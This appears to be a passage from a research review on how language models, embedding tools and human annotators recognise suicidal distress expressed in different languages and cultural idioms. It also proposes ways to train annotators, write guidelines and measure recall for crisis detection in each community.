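Translation had the opposite effect on phrases from India. In *Lost without translation* (2025), Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues collected 247 phrases in 11 languages that people might use when asked about their mood over the past two weeks. Mental health professionals supplied most of them from memory of their patients. Each phrase expressed depression, an ordinary mood, or one of two kinds of mania. For example, *Tumba bejaar agutte* is Kannada for "I've been feeling very upset".

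The researchers tested embedding models, which turn each phrase into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for phrases with similar meanings. A computer then sorted the phrases into four groups using only those numbers. The score below is about 0 if the groups match the four moods no better than chance and 1 if they match perfectly.

| Version of the phrases | Score |
|---|---|
| Original languages, Indian scripts | 0.002 |
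| Original languages, Roman letters | 0.003 |
| English, by an Indian translation service | 0.114 |
| English, by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.601 |
| English, by bilingual psychiatrists | 0.616 |
| The psychiatrists' English, translated into Chinese | 0.671 |

Shivaprakash and colleagues conclude that current models cannot meaningfully represent moods expressed in Indian languages, but their test does not quite establish this. The computer was not told to sort the phrases by mood, and because they were in 11 languages, it may have sorted them by language instead. Translating them all into English removes the language differences. A fairer test would check whether a simple classifier can learn to identify mood from the models' original numerical representations of the phrases.

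We can also infer little about chatbots from this result. Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations worked nearly as well as the psychiatrists', so that chat model must have interpreted most of the phrases correctly. Misreading is a greater danger for tools that rely on embeddings, such as a search for past messages similar to a known crisis. The errors in this test are confusions among four moods, so they can't be sorted into missed crises and false alarms.

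### Invented patients in four languages

Real clinical conversations are scarce in languages other than English, so some researchers have a model play patients instead. Xu and Abdullah (2026), in *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets*, started with 12 English descriptions of patients with different levels of depression. They changed only the nationality and the language, and had GPT-4o-mini interview each patient. Five models then read the interviews in pairs and judged which patient was more depressed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, excluding ties. Guessing would score 50%.

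| Judge | English | Mandarin | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.5% | 86.4% | 87.9% | 92.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.8% | 84.8% | 83.3% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 89.4% | 80.3% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 98.2% | 84.6% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 65.4% | 45.5% |

An error could arise because the invented patient expressed the depression badly or because the judge misread it, and Xu and Abdullah acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. In the table, GPT-4o-mini ranked 61 of the 66 Bengali pairs correctly, so those interviews contained enough to tell the patients apart, and Llama must have failed on them mostly because it misread them. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the interviewer's lines, which may have helped it. In Mandarin, all five judges lost between 8 and 14 points. A weakness in the interviews would explain that more simply than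 five separate weaknesses in the judges.

GPT-4o-mini's gap between English and Bengali is two pairs, out of only 66 per language. A ranking also cannot show missed cases, because a judge could put every patient in the right order and still think none of them needed help.

### What models expect from a nationality

The earliest of these studies, *Can large language models be sensitive to culture suicide risk assessment?* (Levkovich, Shinan-Altman and Elyoseph, 2024), gave ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 short descriptions of people from Greece, where the suicide rate is low, and South Korea, where it is high. It did not vary the language of the messages. ChatGPT-4 rated the South Koreans higher on the risks of a severe suicide attempt and death from a suicidal act, but not on the risks of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt. It rated men higher than women on all four risks.

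The researchers interpreted this as cultural sensitivity, but it could equally be a stereotype drawn from national statistics. The people were invented and had no true level of risk, so nobody could count misses or false alarms.

In *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?*, Sakai, An and colleagues (2025) tested whether models portray depression differently by country. They told GPT-4o and four small open-weight models to answer as a depressed person from the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan, China or India, and to choose one, three or five symptoms from a list of 14. Based on clinical studies, they expected more bodily symptoms from the Asian characters. In English, only three of 30 combinations of model and prompt produced that pattern. The models kept choosing tiredness and depressed mood, whatever the nationality.

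Prompts in Japanese, Chinese and Hindi brought half of the 30 combinations closer to the expected pattern, but GPT-4o moved further away from it. In English, the models chose suicidal ideas least often, close to 0% of the times they could have. In the local languages, that rose to only 6%. Sakai and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages models from mentioning suicide. If so, a developer who uses such models to generate training messages would get very few about suicide.

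It is unclear how much failing this test should count against a model. Psychiatrists dispute what the difference in bodily symptoms means, and Sakai and colleagues note that the difference depends partly on whether researchers use interviews or questionnaires. A model could also pass by repeating a stereotype, such as giving every character from China a headache. The test contains no messages to interpret, so it measures what models associate with a country, not how they would interpret what someone living there writes.

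### Recognising a crisis and replying badly

A model can recognise that someone is suicidal and still answer poorly. Rein and colleagues measured recognition and response separately for 25 leading models in English. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met all the clinicians' criteria for recognising the crisis, its reply left out at least one step the clinicians wanted for connecting the person with help.

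Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *CompAIssionate Other*, tested whether mentioning an identity changes how well chatbots recognise suicide or self-harm risk, or how they reply. They took English posts by people who were suicidal or harming themselves and added a sentence such as "I'm an immigrant" or "I'm White" to the start of each. The share of replies that recognised the risk ranged from about 50% for Phi-4-mini, a small model, to at least 96% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest of the six models tested. Within each model, that share differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities.

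Stating the writer's identity did change how some models explained the distress. In one post, the writer was recovering from surgery and worried about rent. The reply mentioned "financial worries" when the post began "I'm White", but "your immigration status" when it began "I'm an immigrant", although the writer had not linked the distress to being an immigrant. Gemini attributed the distress to being an immigrant in 14% of replies on one data set and 34% on the other. For majority identities, its rate was 0.5% or less. The models rarely offered immigrants a support service meant for immigrants.

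Instructions written with a clinician cut the unsupported explanations to less than 1% of replies about marginalised identities. The instructions also led the models to mention identity less in general, which could make replies less helpful to someone whose distress does come from discrimination.

These posts differed only in the label attached to the writer, and all described the distress in the same plain English. The study's equal recognition rates therefore do not show whether Gemini would recognise unfamiliar idioms such as *dusukasi*.

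*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes a more relevant case, in which a simulated elderly widow told Grok 4.3 that she sometimes wished God would take her already. The model replied in a warm, familiar tone, beginning with "Aiyah", an exclamation common in Singapore and among Chinese speakers. The evaluators judged that the model had recognised the risk during the conversation but treated her wish as normal. A rater who speaks like the widow might well prefer this reply to a stiff one with a helpline number. The researchers present the case as an illustration of one way to fail, so it does not show how often this happens.

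*Between Help and Harm*, by Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, found that indirect or ambiguous signs of risk were a weakness for all five models tested, even GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2, which rarely gave harmful replies overall. The problem may be larger than these results suggest. GPT-4o-mini assigned a crisis category to each of the 2,046 test messages, and the automated judge saw that category when it scored the replies. If GPT-4o-mini mistook an idiom of distress for ordinary talk, a reply that made the same mistake could still score well.

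*VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for veiled distress, with 10,003 prompts that draw partly on sources from Singapore. Six automated profiles score each reply, three imitating individual peer supporters and three imitating individual clinicians. Keeping the profiles separate preserves the kind of disagreement that Jafari and colleagues found among their psychiatrists. But a high score means only that an imitation of one practitioner would approve of the reply.

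### Explanations other than biased labels

A chatbot might underrate distress in Chinese messages because annotators took such messages too lightly, but several causes that don't involve annotators could have the same effect.

Models learn first from ordinary text, most of it in English and a few other languages. A shortage of text would explain why the small models in Xu and Abdullah's experiment did so much worse in Bengali and Hindi than in English. It explains Xu and Hu's results less well, because Chinese text is plentiful and Qwen3, which a Chinese company developed, lost more recall in Chinese than GPT-4o did.

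The content of the text could matter more than the amount. Xu and Hu suggest that Chinese writing may link mental illness with shame and loss of face, and that a model prompted in Chinese may draw on those attitudes. The higher stigma scores fit this idea, but they do not show that the same attitudes lowered the depression ratings, since nobody has tested whether changing one changes the other.

Tokenisation is another possible explanation. A model reads text as tokens, fragments from a fixed vocabulary that developers build from training text. A common English word is usually one token, while a Kannada word may break into many small pieces that carry little meaning on their own. Writing the Indian phrases in Roman letters changes their tokens completely, but the score stayed near zero, so changing the tokens was not enough to fix the problem. This is a weak test, because both spellings may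 break up badly.

The strongest evidence is for errors caused by translation. GPT-4 missed far more illegal content in the translated Korean posts than in the originals, although the expert labels stayed the same.

Missing labels could also cause these errors. If a developer collects crisis labels mainly in English, the model has to apply what it learned to Chinese, and it may do so imperfectly. The resulting misses would look the same as those caused by careless Chinese labels, but the developer would need labels in more languages and might have no reason to replace any annotators.

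### An experiment that would isolate the labels

To find out how labels affect a model's errors, researchers could collect several thousand messages in Bangla and have all of them labeled twice, once by people from the writers' community and once by outsiders who read Bangla well. They would then train two copies of the same model with identical settings, one on each set of labels. The text and tokens are the same for both copies, so a consistent difference in their errors must come from the labels.

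"Consistent" matters because training involves chance, so the researchers would need to train several copies of the model on each set of labels. They should also train copies on labels from two different panels of insiders, because the gap between insiders and outsiders has to be larger than the gap between the two insider panels.

The final test needs a standard that neither group of annotators supplied, such as a clinical interview with each writer. If the insiders' labels were the standard, the copy trained on them would score higher almost by definition.

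Repeating the experiment with English translations of the same messages would show how much translation adds to the miss rate. The table gives invented miss rates for the four resulting models.

| Training and test messages | Outsiders' labels | Insiders' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bangla | 30% | 18% |
| English translation | 36% | 24% |

In this example, the outsiders' labels raise the miss rate by 12 percentage points in either language, and translation raises it by six with either set of labels. The 18% still missed in the best case have other causes, such as a shortage of Bangla text or messages that nobody could interpret correctly without asking a question. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to set the four models' thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate.

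*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) describes an experiment that includes half of this design. Operators on Lebanon's national lifeline asked callers about suicidal thoughts and recorded the answers on the Columbia scale. The researchers trained models on the Arabic transcripts and on English translations, using the same recorded answers as labels for both, so any difference between the Arabic and English models cannot come from the labels. There were 373 calls for the broader of two risk categories, and 52.3% of them were positive.

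To complete the design, Lebanese and foreign annotators could each label the transcripts without seeing the operators' records. The researchers would train models on both new sets of labels and compare the models' predictions for other calls with what those callers had told the operators. Callers can conceal suicidal thoughts from operators too, but the operators had at least asked about them.

People outside the companies cannot retrain a commercial chatbot this way. They can more easily compare two versions of an open-weight model, because some developers release both the base model, trained only to predict text, and the finished chatbot. If the base model already underrates distress in Chinese, the later crisis and preference labels did not create the problem, though they may have failed to correct it. If the gap appears only in the finished chatbot, those labels may be the cause, but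 so may anything else the developer changed between the two versions.

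## What should annotator training and guidelines contain?

Guidelines should have annotators record what a message says separately from what it may mean in the writer's community, and training should include practice on locally worded cases. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Researchers have tried practice rounds, regular meetings and explanatory notes with AI data annotators, usually on subjects other than suicide. The methods for collecting local expressions, checking translations and correcting for strict or lenient raters come from health surveys and from global mental health, a field concerned mainly with care in poorer countries. No known study has trained crisis-message annotators with those methods and then checked whether the labels improved.

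### What researchers have tried with annotators

Annotators are usually prepared with a practice round. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests chatbots' advice, describes a typical one. Two raters separately score the same ten replies from 0 to 3, then discuss any scores that differ by two points or more and agree on how to treat recurring ambiguities. In the main task, they must justify every 0 and every 3 in writing, and they have a column for noting anything unclear.

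Annotators often still disagree a lot after receiving written criteria and a little practice, as did the three psychiatrists who scored chatbot replies. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), 15 native Korean speakers scored chatbot answers from 1 to 5 after half an hour of training, using a detailed rubric and a reference answer. Pairs of annotators gave the same score 52.2% of the time, differed by one point 30.7% of the time, and differed by more than one point 17.1% of the time.

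Meeting again to discuss the criteria can raise agreement without making the labels more informative. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), two annotators judged 120 recordings of AI agents at work. They agreed on only 65.0% of one of three types of label, so they held a meeting, revised the guideline and assigned that type again for every recording. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa slipped from 0.317 to 0.306. Kappa is

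(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

and the published figures imply that chance agreement rose from about 49% to 63%. Chance agreement rises when both annotators give most items the same label. Training that made crisis annotators choose "no crisis" more often would produce the same pattern, and a developer who looked only at raw agreement would think it had worked.

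Regular contact with the people running the project seems to help more. The annotators in *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) met with the research team, which calculated their agreement every week. Their alpha averaged 0.248 higher than in a data set of similar size that crowd workers had labelled from a template, with no feedback. The two groups labelled different data, so the meetings may not explain the whole difference.

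*TIDE* (2023) describes something close to an on-screen glossary. Annotators judged whether online comments were toxic, and in two versions of the task the screen highlighted certain words and explained their context. A judgment took 33 seconds without this help, 60 seconds with notes on identity groups, and 46 seconds with notes on both identity groups and the words' connotations. At those speeds, labeling 10,000 messages with five annotators each would take about 460 hours without help, 830 with the identity notes, and 640 with both kinds of notes. The annotators who had only the identity notes took the longest but rated the task easiest.

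### Collecting and translating expressions

A glossary can only explain expressions its authors know about. Researchers in global mental health usually look for expressions of distress in three ways. In free-listing, they ask many people an open question, such as what problems women face after giving birth, and write down every answer in the speaker's own words. In key-informant interviews, they talk in more depth with people who hear about a lot of suffering, such as healers, midwives or local clinicians. In focus groups, several people discuss the terms, which can show where they disagree about meanings.

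Böttche, Kampisiou and colleagues (2021), in *From Formative Research to Cultural Adaptation*, used all three to adapt a psychological treatment for Arabic-speaking refugees in Germany. They interviewed 20 Arabic speakers with no medical or psychosocial background, 11 Arabic-speaking mental health professionals, and six experts who worked with refugees. Two focus groups then discussed the points where the interviews conflicted, and four more Arabic-speaking experts reviewed the proposed changes.

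How often people mention a complaint is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. On a checklist of symptoms, all 20 lay people and all 11 professionals marked tiredness. The team therefore mentioned it in the introduction to the treatment, where a familiar complaint might put readers at ease. But annotators can't use a complaint that nearly every distressed person shares, such as the bereaved user's "so tired", to tell who is suicidal. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to collect patients' own descriptions of their distress and examine how well particular expressions predict self-harm and suicide.

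The broadest evidence on this kind of work comes from *The integration of idioms of distress into mental health assessments and interventions* (Cork, Kaiser and White, 2019), a review of 29 papers whose researchers had built idioms into questionnaires or treatments. Most, but not all, of the questionnaires did reasonably well in tests of reliability and validity. Local wording does not remove the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. One Haitian questionnaire for depression found an acceptable share of cases but also flagged too many people without the disorder, and its designers could not fix this without missing too many real cases.

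The translations were weaker. In a careful translation, two or more translators work separately and then settle their differences. Others, who have not seen the original, translate the result back. A committee compares the versions, and people from the intended community try out the final text. Seventeen of the papers described how they had translated idioms, and all but one were unclear or inadequate on at least one point of Cork and colleagues' checklist. None earned the top grade for translating in both directions, which required several translations each way. A committee reviewed the idioms in only five. Some teams may have done better work than they described, but a developer who wanted to reuse their terms could not tell.

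Translating a term back into the original language is not enough on its own. One translator could render the Malian idiom *dusukasi* as "crying heart", and another could translate that back to *dusukasi*. The terms would match, but an American annotator would still not learn that "feeling" *dusukasi* is ordinary sadness while "having" it is a serious condition. The committee and the trial with local readers are the steps most likely to reveal this difference. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues likewise recommend translating suicide assessments with people who speak the language and take part in the community.

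Some idioms have no equivalent, even in a careful translation. Cork and colleagues also warn against a "category fallacy", Kleinman's term for treating one culture's diagnostic category as if it applied everywhere. The designers of a Sri Lankan depression scale kept the idioms associated with a diagnosis of depression and concluded that only some idioms help to detect illness. Cork and colleagues object that the excluded idioms might point to a condition missing from the American diagnostic manual. This is less of a problem for crisis labels, because researchers can ask people who use an expression whether they have thought about ending their lives without first deciding whether the expression means depression.

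### The Nepal detection tool

The best-tested example of giving lay people locally worded descriptions of distress is the Community Informant Detection Tool from Nepal, which has about one psychiatrist for every 450,000 people. *Improving detection of mental health problems in community settings in Nepal* (Subba, Luitel and colleagues, 2017) describes its development. Community informants, who include health volunteers and members of mothers' groups, read a paragraph about an invented person and consider whether anyone they know resembles that person.

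The team began with a list of symptoms for each condition, 26 of them for depression. A panel of 25 Nepali mental health professionals rated each symptom from 1 to 3. A 3 meant that the symptom was common in the condition and that anyone could understand the wording, including people with no schooling. For the feeling that life is not worth living, the list gave three everyday phrases, including *jiwan bekaar lagne* (to feel that life is worthless). This symptom scored 2.74, slightly above disturbed sleep. The team put the eight to ten best symptoms for each condition into a short story. Then 25 local people told the researchers whether they could follow it.

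Informants first rate how well the person matches the story, from "no match" to "very good match". They then answer yes or no to whether the problems interfere with daily life and whether the person wants support. They refer anyone who is at least a moderate match if the answer to either question is yes. The researchers kept the graded scale from their first draft because local people preferred having several options. One pharmacist objected that a plain "yes" would feel like handing down a decision, and that nobody should identify an illness from the story alone.

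*Accuracy of proactive case finding for mental disorders by community informants* (Jordans, Kohrt and colleagues, 2015) reports standard diagnostic interviews with 110 people whom informants had flagged and 85 whom they had not. In the flagged group, 64% had a disorder, compared with 7% of the others. Most people in any village go unflagged, so even 7% can mean many missed cases. If the 85 were typical, 1,000 unflagged people would include about 70 with a disorder.

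After half a day's training, informants found the stories about depression and children's behaviour the most difficult to use. Subba and colleagues report that informants in the accuracy study, who had a full day of theory and practice, detected depression more accurately than any other condition. These were two separate studies, but the comparison suggests that a longer and more practical session is worth paying for.

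Later research mostly measured whether people got help. Jordans, Kohrt and colleagues (2017), in *Proactive community case-finding to facilitate treatment seeking for mental disorders, Nepal*, followed up 509 people whom informants had flagged. Two thirds (341) went to a clinic because they had been flagged, and 264 of those began treatment. Depression again stood out, because 92 people reached a clinic after matching the depression story but the clinics diagnosed only 42 people with depression. For psychosis, 90 people reached a clinic and 82 were diagnosed. Either the informants saw depression in people who didn't have it or the clinic staff missed it.

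The randomised trial *Evaluation of Proactive Community Case Detection to Increase Help Seeking* (2020) compared 12 health facilities whose volunteers learned to use the tool with 12 whose volunteers had equally long training without it. The median facility in the first group registered 47% more patients over six months, but those facilities also served larger populations. The median number of patients relative to population was about 25% higher, and the difference in patients per volunteer was not statistically significant.

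Other countries have adapted the method. *Proactive detection of people in need of mental healthcare* (van den Broek, Ponniah and colleagues, 2021) reports that counsellors in Sri Lanka agreed that 69% of the children and families flagged by community members needed treatment. *A community case detection tool to promote help-seeking for mental health care* (2024) reports that children's use of services in Ugandan refugee settlements was on average about 17 times higher (plausibly 8 to 35 times) with the tool than with ordinary awareness campaigns. But the review *Interventions to increase help-seeking for mental health care* reports that only four of 16 studies that combined awareness-raising, detection and encouragement found a significant rise in the use of services.

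South African health workers have used a similar tool during routine home visits. *Helping to improve demand for mental health services* (Grant, Kathree and colleagues, 2026) reports that the workers used it in 2,135 households over six months. They referred 360 people, of whom 222 went to a clinic. After the first two days of training, team leaders went along on visits and ran further sessions. The teams that used the tool most had leaders who took an interest in it.

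Annotator training could borrow the tool's whole-person story, graded match and continuing supervision. But much of the tool's accuracy probably comes from context that annotators lack. A health volunteer in a Nepali village has watched her neighbour for years and can ask the family, while an annotator may have one message from a stranger. Subba and colleagues report that an adapted version covering suicide was used in five districts with about a million people after the 2015 earthquakes, but the accuracy figures are for other conditions.

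Subba and colleagues recommend paying informants a flat rate, because a fee for each referral might lead them to refer too many people. Similarly, a bonus for each crisis found could lead annotators to label too many messages as crises, and a low fee per message gives them a reason to rush.

### Asking people what they mean

The German team also had to decide how therapists should raise suicide with patients. Six of the 11 Arabic-speaking professionals advised starting indirectly and only then asking directly about suicidal thoughts and plans. Others preferred to ask directly from the start. Böttche and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to suicide being a crime in some Arab countries, and partly to German rules that require therapists to establish clearly whether a patient is suicidal. They adopted the gradual approach and changed the Arabic words for suicide and suicidal thoughts.

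Their example of an indirect question asks whether the person has thought that they would be better off dead, or about not waking up in the morning. This is nearly the first question of the Columbia scale. "Indirect" here means beginning with passive ideation while still raising the subject of death. Six out of 11 is a bare majority, and the study did not test whether patients answered more honestly when therapists asked in this order.

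The Cultural Formulation Interview, which American psychiatrists added to DSM-5 in 2013, is a more general way to learn what a patient means. According to *EPA guidance on cultural competence training*, it has 16 open questions, takes about 20 minutes and requires about an hour of training. The questions cover how the patient defines the problem, what they think caused it, who supports them, how they have coped, and what help they want now. The interview also has a version for relatives and friends, and 12 extra modules for particular groups and situations.

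*A Hispanic Female Presenting With the Cultural Syndrome "El Salto"* (Barcelo, Blair and colleagues, 2025) describes an 87-year-old woman from Cuba who told her psychiatrists in Miami about *un salto*, "a jump", in her abdomen. A doctor might have looked only for a stomach problem. When the psychiatrists asked about causes, she said that it came when she was worried about her family. When they asked about her background, she explained that people in her community use the word for the body's reaction to stress, and that her mother and grandmother had felt it too. She was not suicidal, but she had an anxiety disorder and depression.

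One case can't show how often the interview changes a diagnosis. *Culture hidden in plain sight* explains that the interview's international trials measured whether it was practical, acceptable to patients and clinicians, and able to produce useful information. Those measures don't show whether clinicians reach the right conclusion more often. The questions also don't always work well in other settings. Shariati, Keshavarz-Akhlaghi and colleagues (2018), in *The Content Validity of the Cultural Formulation Interview (CFI)*, carefully translated the interview into Persian and had a panel assess the result. The translation's content validity index, which reflects how relevant experts consider the questions, was 0.51, and researchers usually want at least 0.8.

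Annotators can't interview anyone, so they can use the interview only as a list of things they don't know. A chatbot can ask one or two of its questions. Barcelo and colleagues suggest asking how the patient would describe the feeling to a close friend or relative, which invites an explanation without assuming anything about where the patient comes from.

### Correcting for strict and lenient annotators

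Two annotators can understand a message the same way and still score it differently because one is stricter. People can also use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), where annotators rated the look of images or designs from 1 to 5, one annotator gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time and another did so 81% of the time.

Survey researchers correct for this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of invented people that every respondent rates as well as their own health. Because everyone rates the same descriptions, differences in the ratings show how each person uses the scale. Suppose two annotators rate the severity of three fixed cases and two real messages on a scale of 1 to 5.

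| Item | First annotator | Second annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Case A: grieving, and says they want to live | 2 | 1 |
| Case B: wishes not to wake up | 4 | 2 |
| Case C: is thinking of ending their life | 5 | 4 |
| The bereaved user's message | 3 | 3 |
| Another message | 4 | 2 |

Both annotators gave the bereaved user's message a 3, but the first placed it below a wish not to wake up and the second placed it above. They gave the other message different numbers, but both placed it level with case B.

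Such a correction reversed the result in *Experience and Reporting of Postnatal Depression Across Cultures* (Bluett-Duncan, Pickles and colleagues, 2023), which compared 549 mothers in Bangalore with 828 in north-west England on a ten-item postnatal depression questionnaire. On the raw answers, the British mothers appeared more depressed, by 0.48 standard deviations. The researchers wrote six vignettes for each item, revised the English and Kannada versions side by side until they matched, and had mothers rate two per item. After the correction, the Indian mothers scored as more depressed, by a quarter of a standard deviation.

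The last item on the questionnaire asks about thoughts of self-harm. The researchers estimated how severe a case had to be before a typical mother chose the next of the four answers. The three thresholds were 3.16, 4.14 and 5.21 in India, and 2.43, 3.01 and 4.20 in Britain. A case at 4.5 would therefore tend to get the most serious answer from a British mother and the second most serious from an Indian one. If annotators in the two countries differed as much, the Indian annotators would probably give the same message a lower severity label, even if both groups understood it perfectly.

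The correction assumes that people rate the vignettes by the same standards they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands each vignette in the same way. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions with older adults in eight African and Asian countries, in questions on mobility and cognition, and found that they failed in comparisons between countries. The first assumption is easier to accept for annotators, because they are judging other people both times. The second is harder to accept, because annotators would understand a fixed case differently if it contained an unfamiliar idiom. Their misreading would then be corrected as if it were leniency.

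The fixed cases therefore need plain wording. Because of that wording, they can show that an annotator is strict or lenient, but not that the annotator has failed to recognise *dusukasi*. The nearest proposal for AI training data is to show each annotator some obvious cases more than once (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026). That measures how consistent an annotator is over time, but it would not reveal a difference between two groups that are each consistent.

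### A proposed guideline entry

The table is an untested proposal for how a guideline could treat the bereaved user's message. The meanings in it are examples, and a real entry would need evidence from the communities concerned.

| Field | Proposed entry |
|---|---|
| Expression | After a death, the user says they are very tired and want to be with the dead person again |
| Literal meaning | The user is tired and misses their mother. They do not mention dying |
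| Possible local meanings | (a) Longing for the mother, or hope of meeting in an afterlife, with no wish to die now. (b) An indirect way of saying that they wish to die. Do not choose between them on the basis of the user's name, religion or country |
| Severity | Score each meaning separately: (a) no suicidal ideation; (b) passive ideation, level 1 on the Columbia scale |
| Confidence | Give each meaning a percentage. Mark "unfamiliar" if you don't know how people in the user's community use the expression |
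| What the chatbot should ask next | After condolences: "When you say you want to be with her, do you ever wish you wouldn't wake up?" If the answer is yes or unclear: "Are you having thoughts of ending your life?" |
| Source and review date | Who reported each meaning, where and when, and when someone will check it again |

The annotator who reads the message as grief might give the first meaning 80% and the second 20%. The one who reads it as a wish to die might give them 30% and 70%. With a single label, they would write "no ideation" and "passive ideation", and a majority vote would discard one of those labels. With this entry, both record a chance of a crisis well above the 9% at which flagging made sense in the earlier example, so both would want the chatbot to ask, even though they still disagree about the user.

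Separating severity from confidence also avoids the common mistake of reading an annotator's uncertainty as a confident judgment of moderate risk. With a single scale, an annotator who is unsure whether a message expresses a wish to die may choose a middle score. The "unfamiliar" box lets a project send a message to someone who knows the expression. Without it, an annotator who has never heard of *dusukasi* would have to guess, and would probably choose "no crisis".

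The same entry can guide raters who compare chatbot replies. If one reply offers only condolences and another gently asks the question, raters would know to prefer the second, however they interpret the message themselves.

### Entries that go stale or stereotype people

A file of such entries still has the faults that anthropologists see in lists of phrases. A review date lets a project retire old entries, if someone is paid to review them. Naming the source of each meaning keeps annotators from applying an observation about young men in one Dhaka slum to all Bangladeshis. Requiring at least two meanings, one of them harmless, reminds annotators that the expression alone doesn't show what a person means. A hurried annotator could still treat the first meaning listed as the answer, so the order should vary from one annotator to the next.

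The entries should also include expressions that the majority uses. None of the studies that Cork and colleagues reviewed had built idioms into a measure for a majority population in a richer country, which they call a blind spot. If a guideline explains *ataque de nervios* but not "I'm so done", annotators will learn that only minorities need interpreting. There is some evidence that cultural questions are useful for everyone. Sadri-Gerrior and colleagues describe a suicide-risk questionnaire, built on the four-factor cultural model, that added predictive information for both minority and non-minority respondents. Psychiatrists in Stockholm used the Cultural Formulation Interview with 62 native Swedish speakers. *What information did the DSM-5 Cultural Formulation Interviews provide* reports that the questions about identity brought out a good deal about social position and a sense of failure,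 although the researchers thought those questions needed rewording.

### The cost of longer guidelines

More fields give annotators more chances to disagree. If two annotators agree 90% of the time on each of five independent fields, they will fill in the whole entry identically only 59% of the time, which would look like a failure next to a single label with 90% agreement. A project should instead measure agreement on each field, which would also show whether annotators disagree about what an expression means or about how serious that meaning is.

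A form's length alone does not seem to determine how well its users agree. The clinicians who used the 30-item form agreed with each other far more than the psychiatrists who gave eight general scores. In the proposed entry, annotators will probably agree on the literal meaning but disagree on the percentages, since few people are used to expressing doubt as a number.

A more certain drawback is the time a full entry takes. If a full entry took three minutes and an ordinary label took 33 seconds, completing a full entry for every message would take more than five times as long. If annotators completed one only for the 5% of messages that contained a listed expression or that they found ambiguous, the average time per message would rise to about 40 seconds. However, an unlisted idiom in a message that seemed clear to the annotator would then get only the ordinary label.

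### Asking the user instead of refining the label

The strongest reason to doubt the value of better guidelines is that the annotator doesn't know whether the user wishes to die, but the user does. Suppose 100 people send the bereaved user's message and 20 of them wish to die. Under any guideline, identical messages get the same label, so the chatbot either treats 80 mourners as being in crisis or overlooks the 20 people who are. If the chatbot instead asks users whether they wish to die, and 15 of the 20 say yes along with two mourners who misunderstand the question, it misses five people and raises two false alarms.

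The result depends on how many people answer truthfully. If only eight of the 20 say yes, the chatbot still misses 12. A "no" should therefore lower the chatbot's estimate of the risk, but not to zero. In the first case, 83 people say no and 6% of them wish to die. In the second, 90 say no and 13% of them do, which is high enough to justify offering a helpline anyway.

Wording and timing probably affect how many people answer truthfully, and the effect may vary by culture, so the advice of the Arabic-speaking professionals matters here. A user from a country that punishes suicide attempts may deny everything if the first question is blunt or if they think their answer could reach the authorities. Some mourners may find any such question hurtful, even after condolences. In the online version of the treatment used by the therapists in Germany, which normally works through written messages,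 a counsellor who sees signs of danger switches to the telephone, an option most chatbots lack.

Even a chatbot that asks good questions needs labelled examples to learn when to ask them, but the labels may need fewer distinctions. For many messages, annotators could decide whether the chatbot should act at once, ask a question or carry on as normal, instead of placing the user on a five-level scale that clinicians designed for people they could question. Annotators would also have to interpret the user's answers, such as when the chatbot asks the bereaved user whether they wish they wouldn't wake up and they reply that it is in God's hands.

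## How could a developer find out which users its labels fail?

A developer would have to check its labels against evidence that did not come from the annotators, separately for each community, and include messages that nobody flagged. No known study has done this for crisis labels. Two figures matter for each community:

Recall = crises labelled as crises / all crises

False-alarm rate = ordinary messages labelled as crises / all ordinary messages

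Both can describe either the annotators' labels or a classifier trained on them. F1 scores are a poor substitute because they depend on how common crises are in each group. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) shows how large this effect can be in a test of whether software can tell that two company names belong to the same corporate family. A program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 98.6 out of 100 where 97.3% of the pairs match, and 18.5 where 10.2% do.

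### Why flagged messages don't reveal misses

Suppose two communities each send a million messages, and 500 in each are real crises. A classifier catches 425 (85%) in the first community and 350 (70%) in the second, and wrongly flags about 10,000 ordinary messages in each. A team that reviews every flag will find fewer real crises in the second community, but it can't tell whether the classifier missed more of them or there were fewer to find. The classifier would also produce 350 correct flags if the second community had only 412 crises and it caught 85% of them.

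The false-alarm rate is easier to estimate. Nearly all messages are ordinary, so the team can divide the number of false flags by the total number of messages and get almost exactly the right rate.

Reports from users, relatives or hospitals can set an upper limit on recall. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) gives the formula for content moderation. If the system correctly caught T cases and people later confirm C cases that it missed, recall is at most T / (T + C). With 350 catches and 50 confirmed misses, recall is at most 87.5%. But a community that hides suicide out of shame will report fewer misses. With only five confirmed misses, the limit rises to 98.6%, so the classifier could seem to serve that community better. T must also include every crisis that any of the developer's systems caught, or the limit will be too low.

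### How many messages would a developer need?

To find misses, someone has to read messages that the classifier passed over. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 85% and 70% recall, and accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference where none exists. The number of true crises it needs from each community is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30) / (0.85 − 0.70)² ≈ 118

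where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% level and 0.84 to the 80% power. If 0.05% of messages qualify, as OpenAI estimated for ChatGPT, annotators would have to read about 236,000 randomly drawn messages per community. At 33 seconds each, that is more than 2,100 hours of work for a single set of labels. Telling 85% from 80% would take about 900 crises, or 1.8 million messages.

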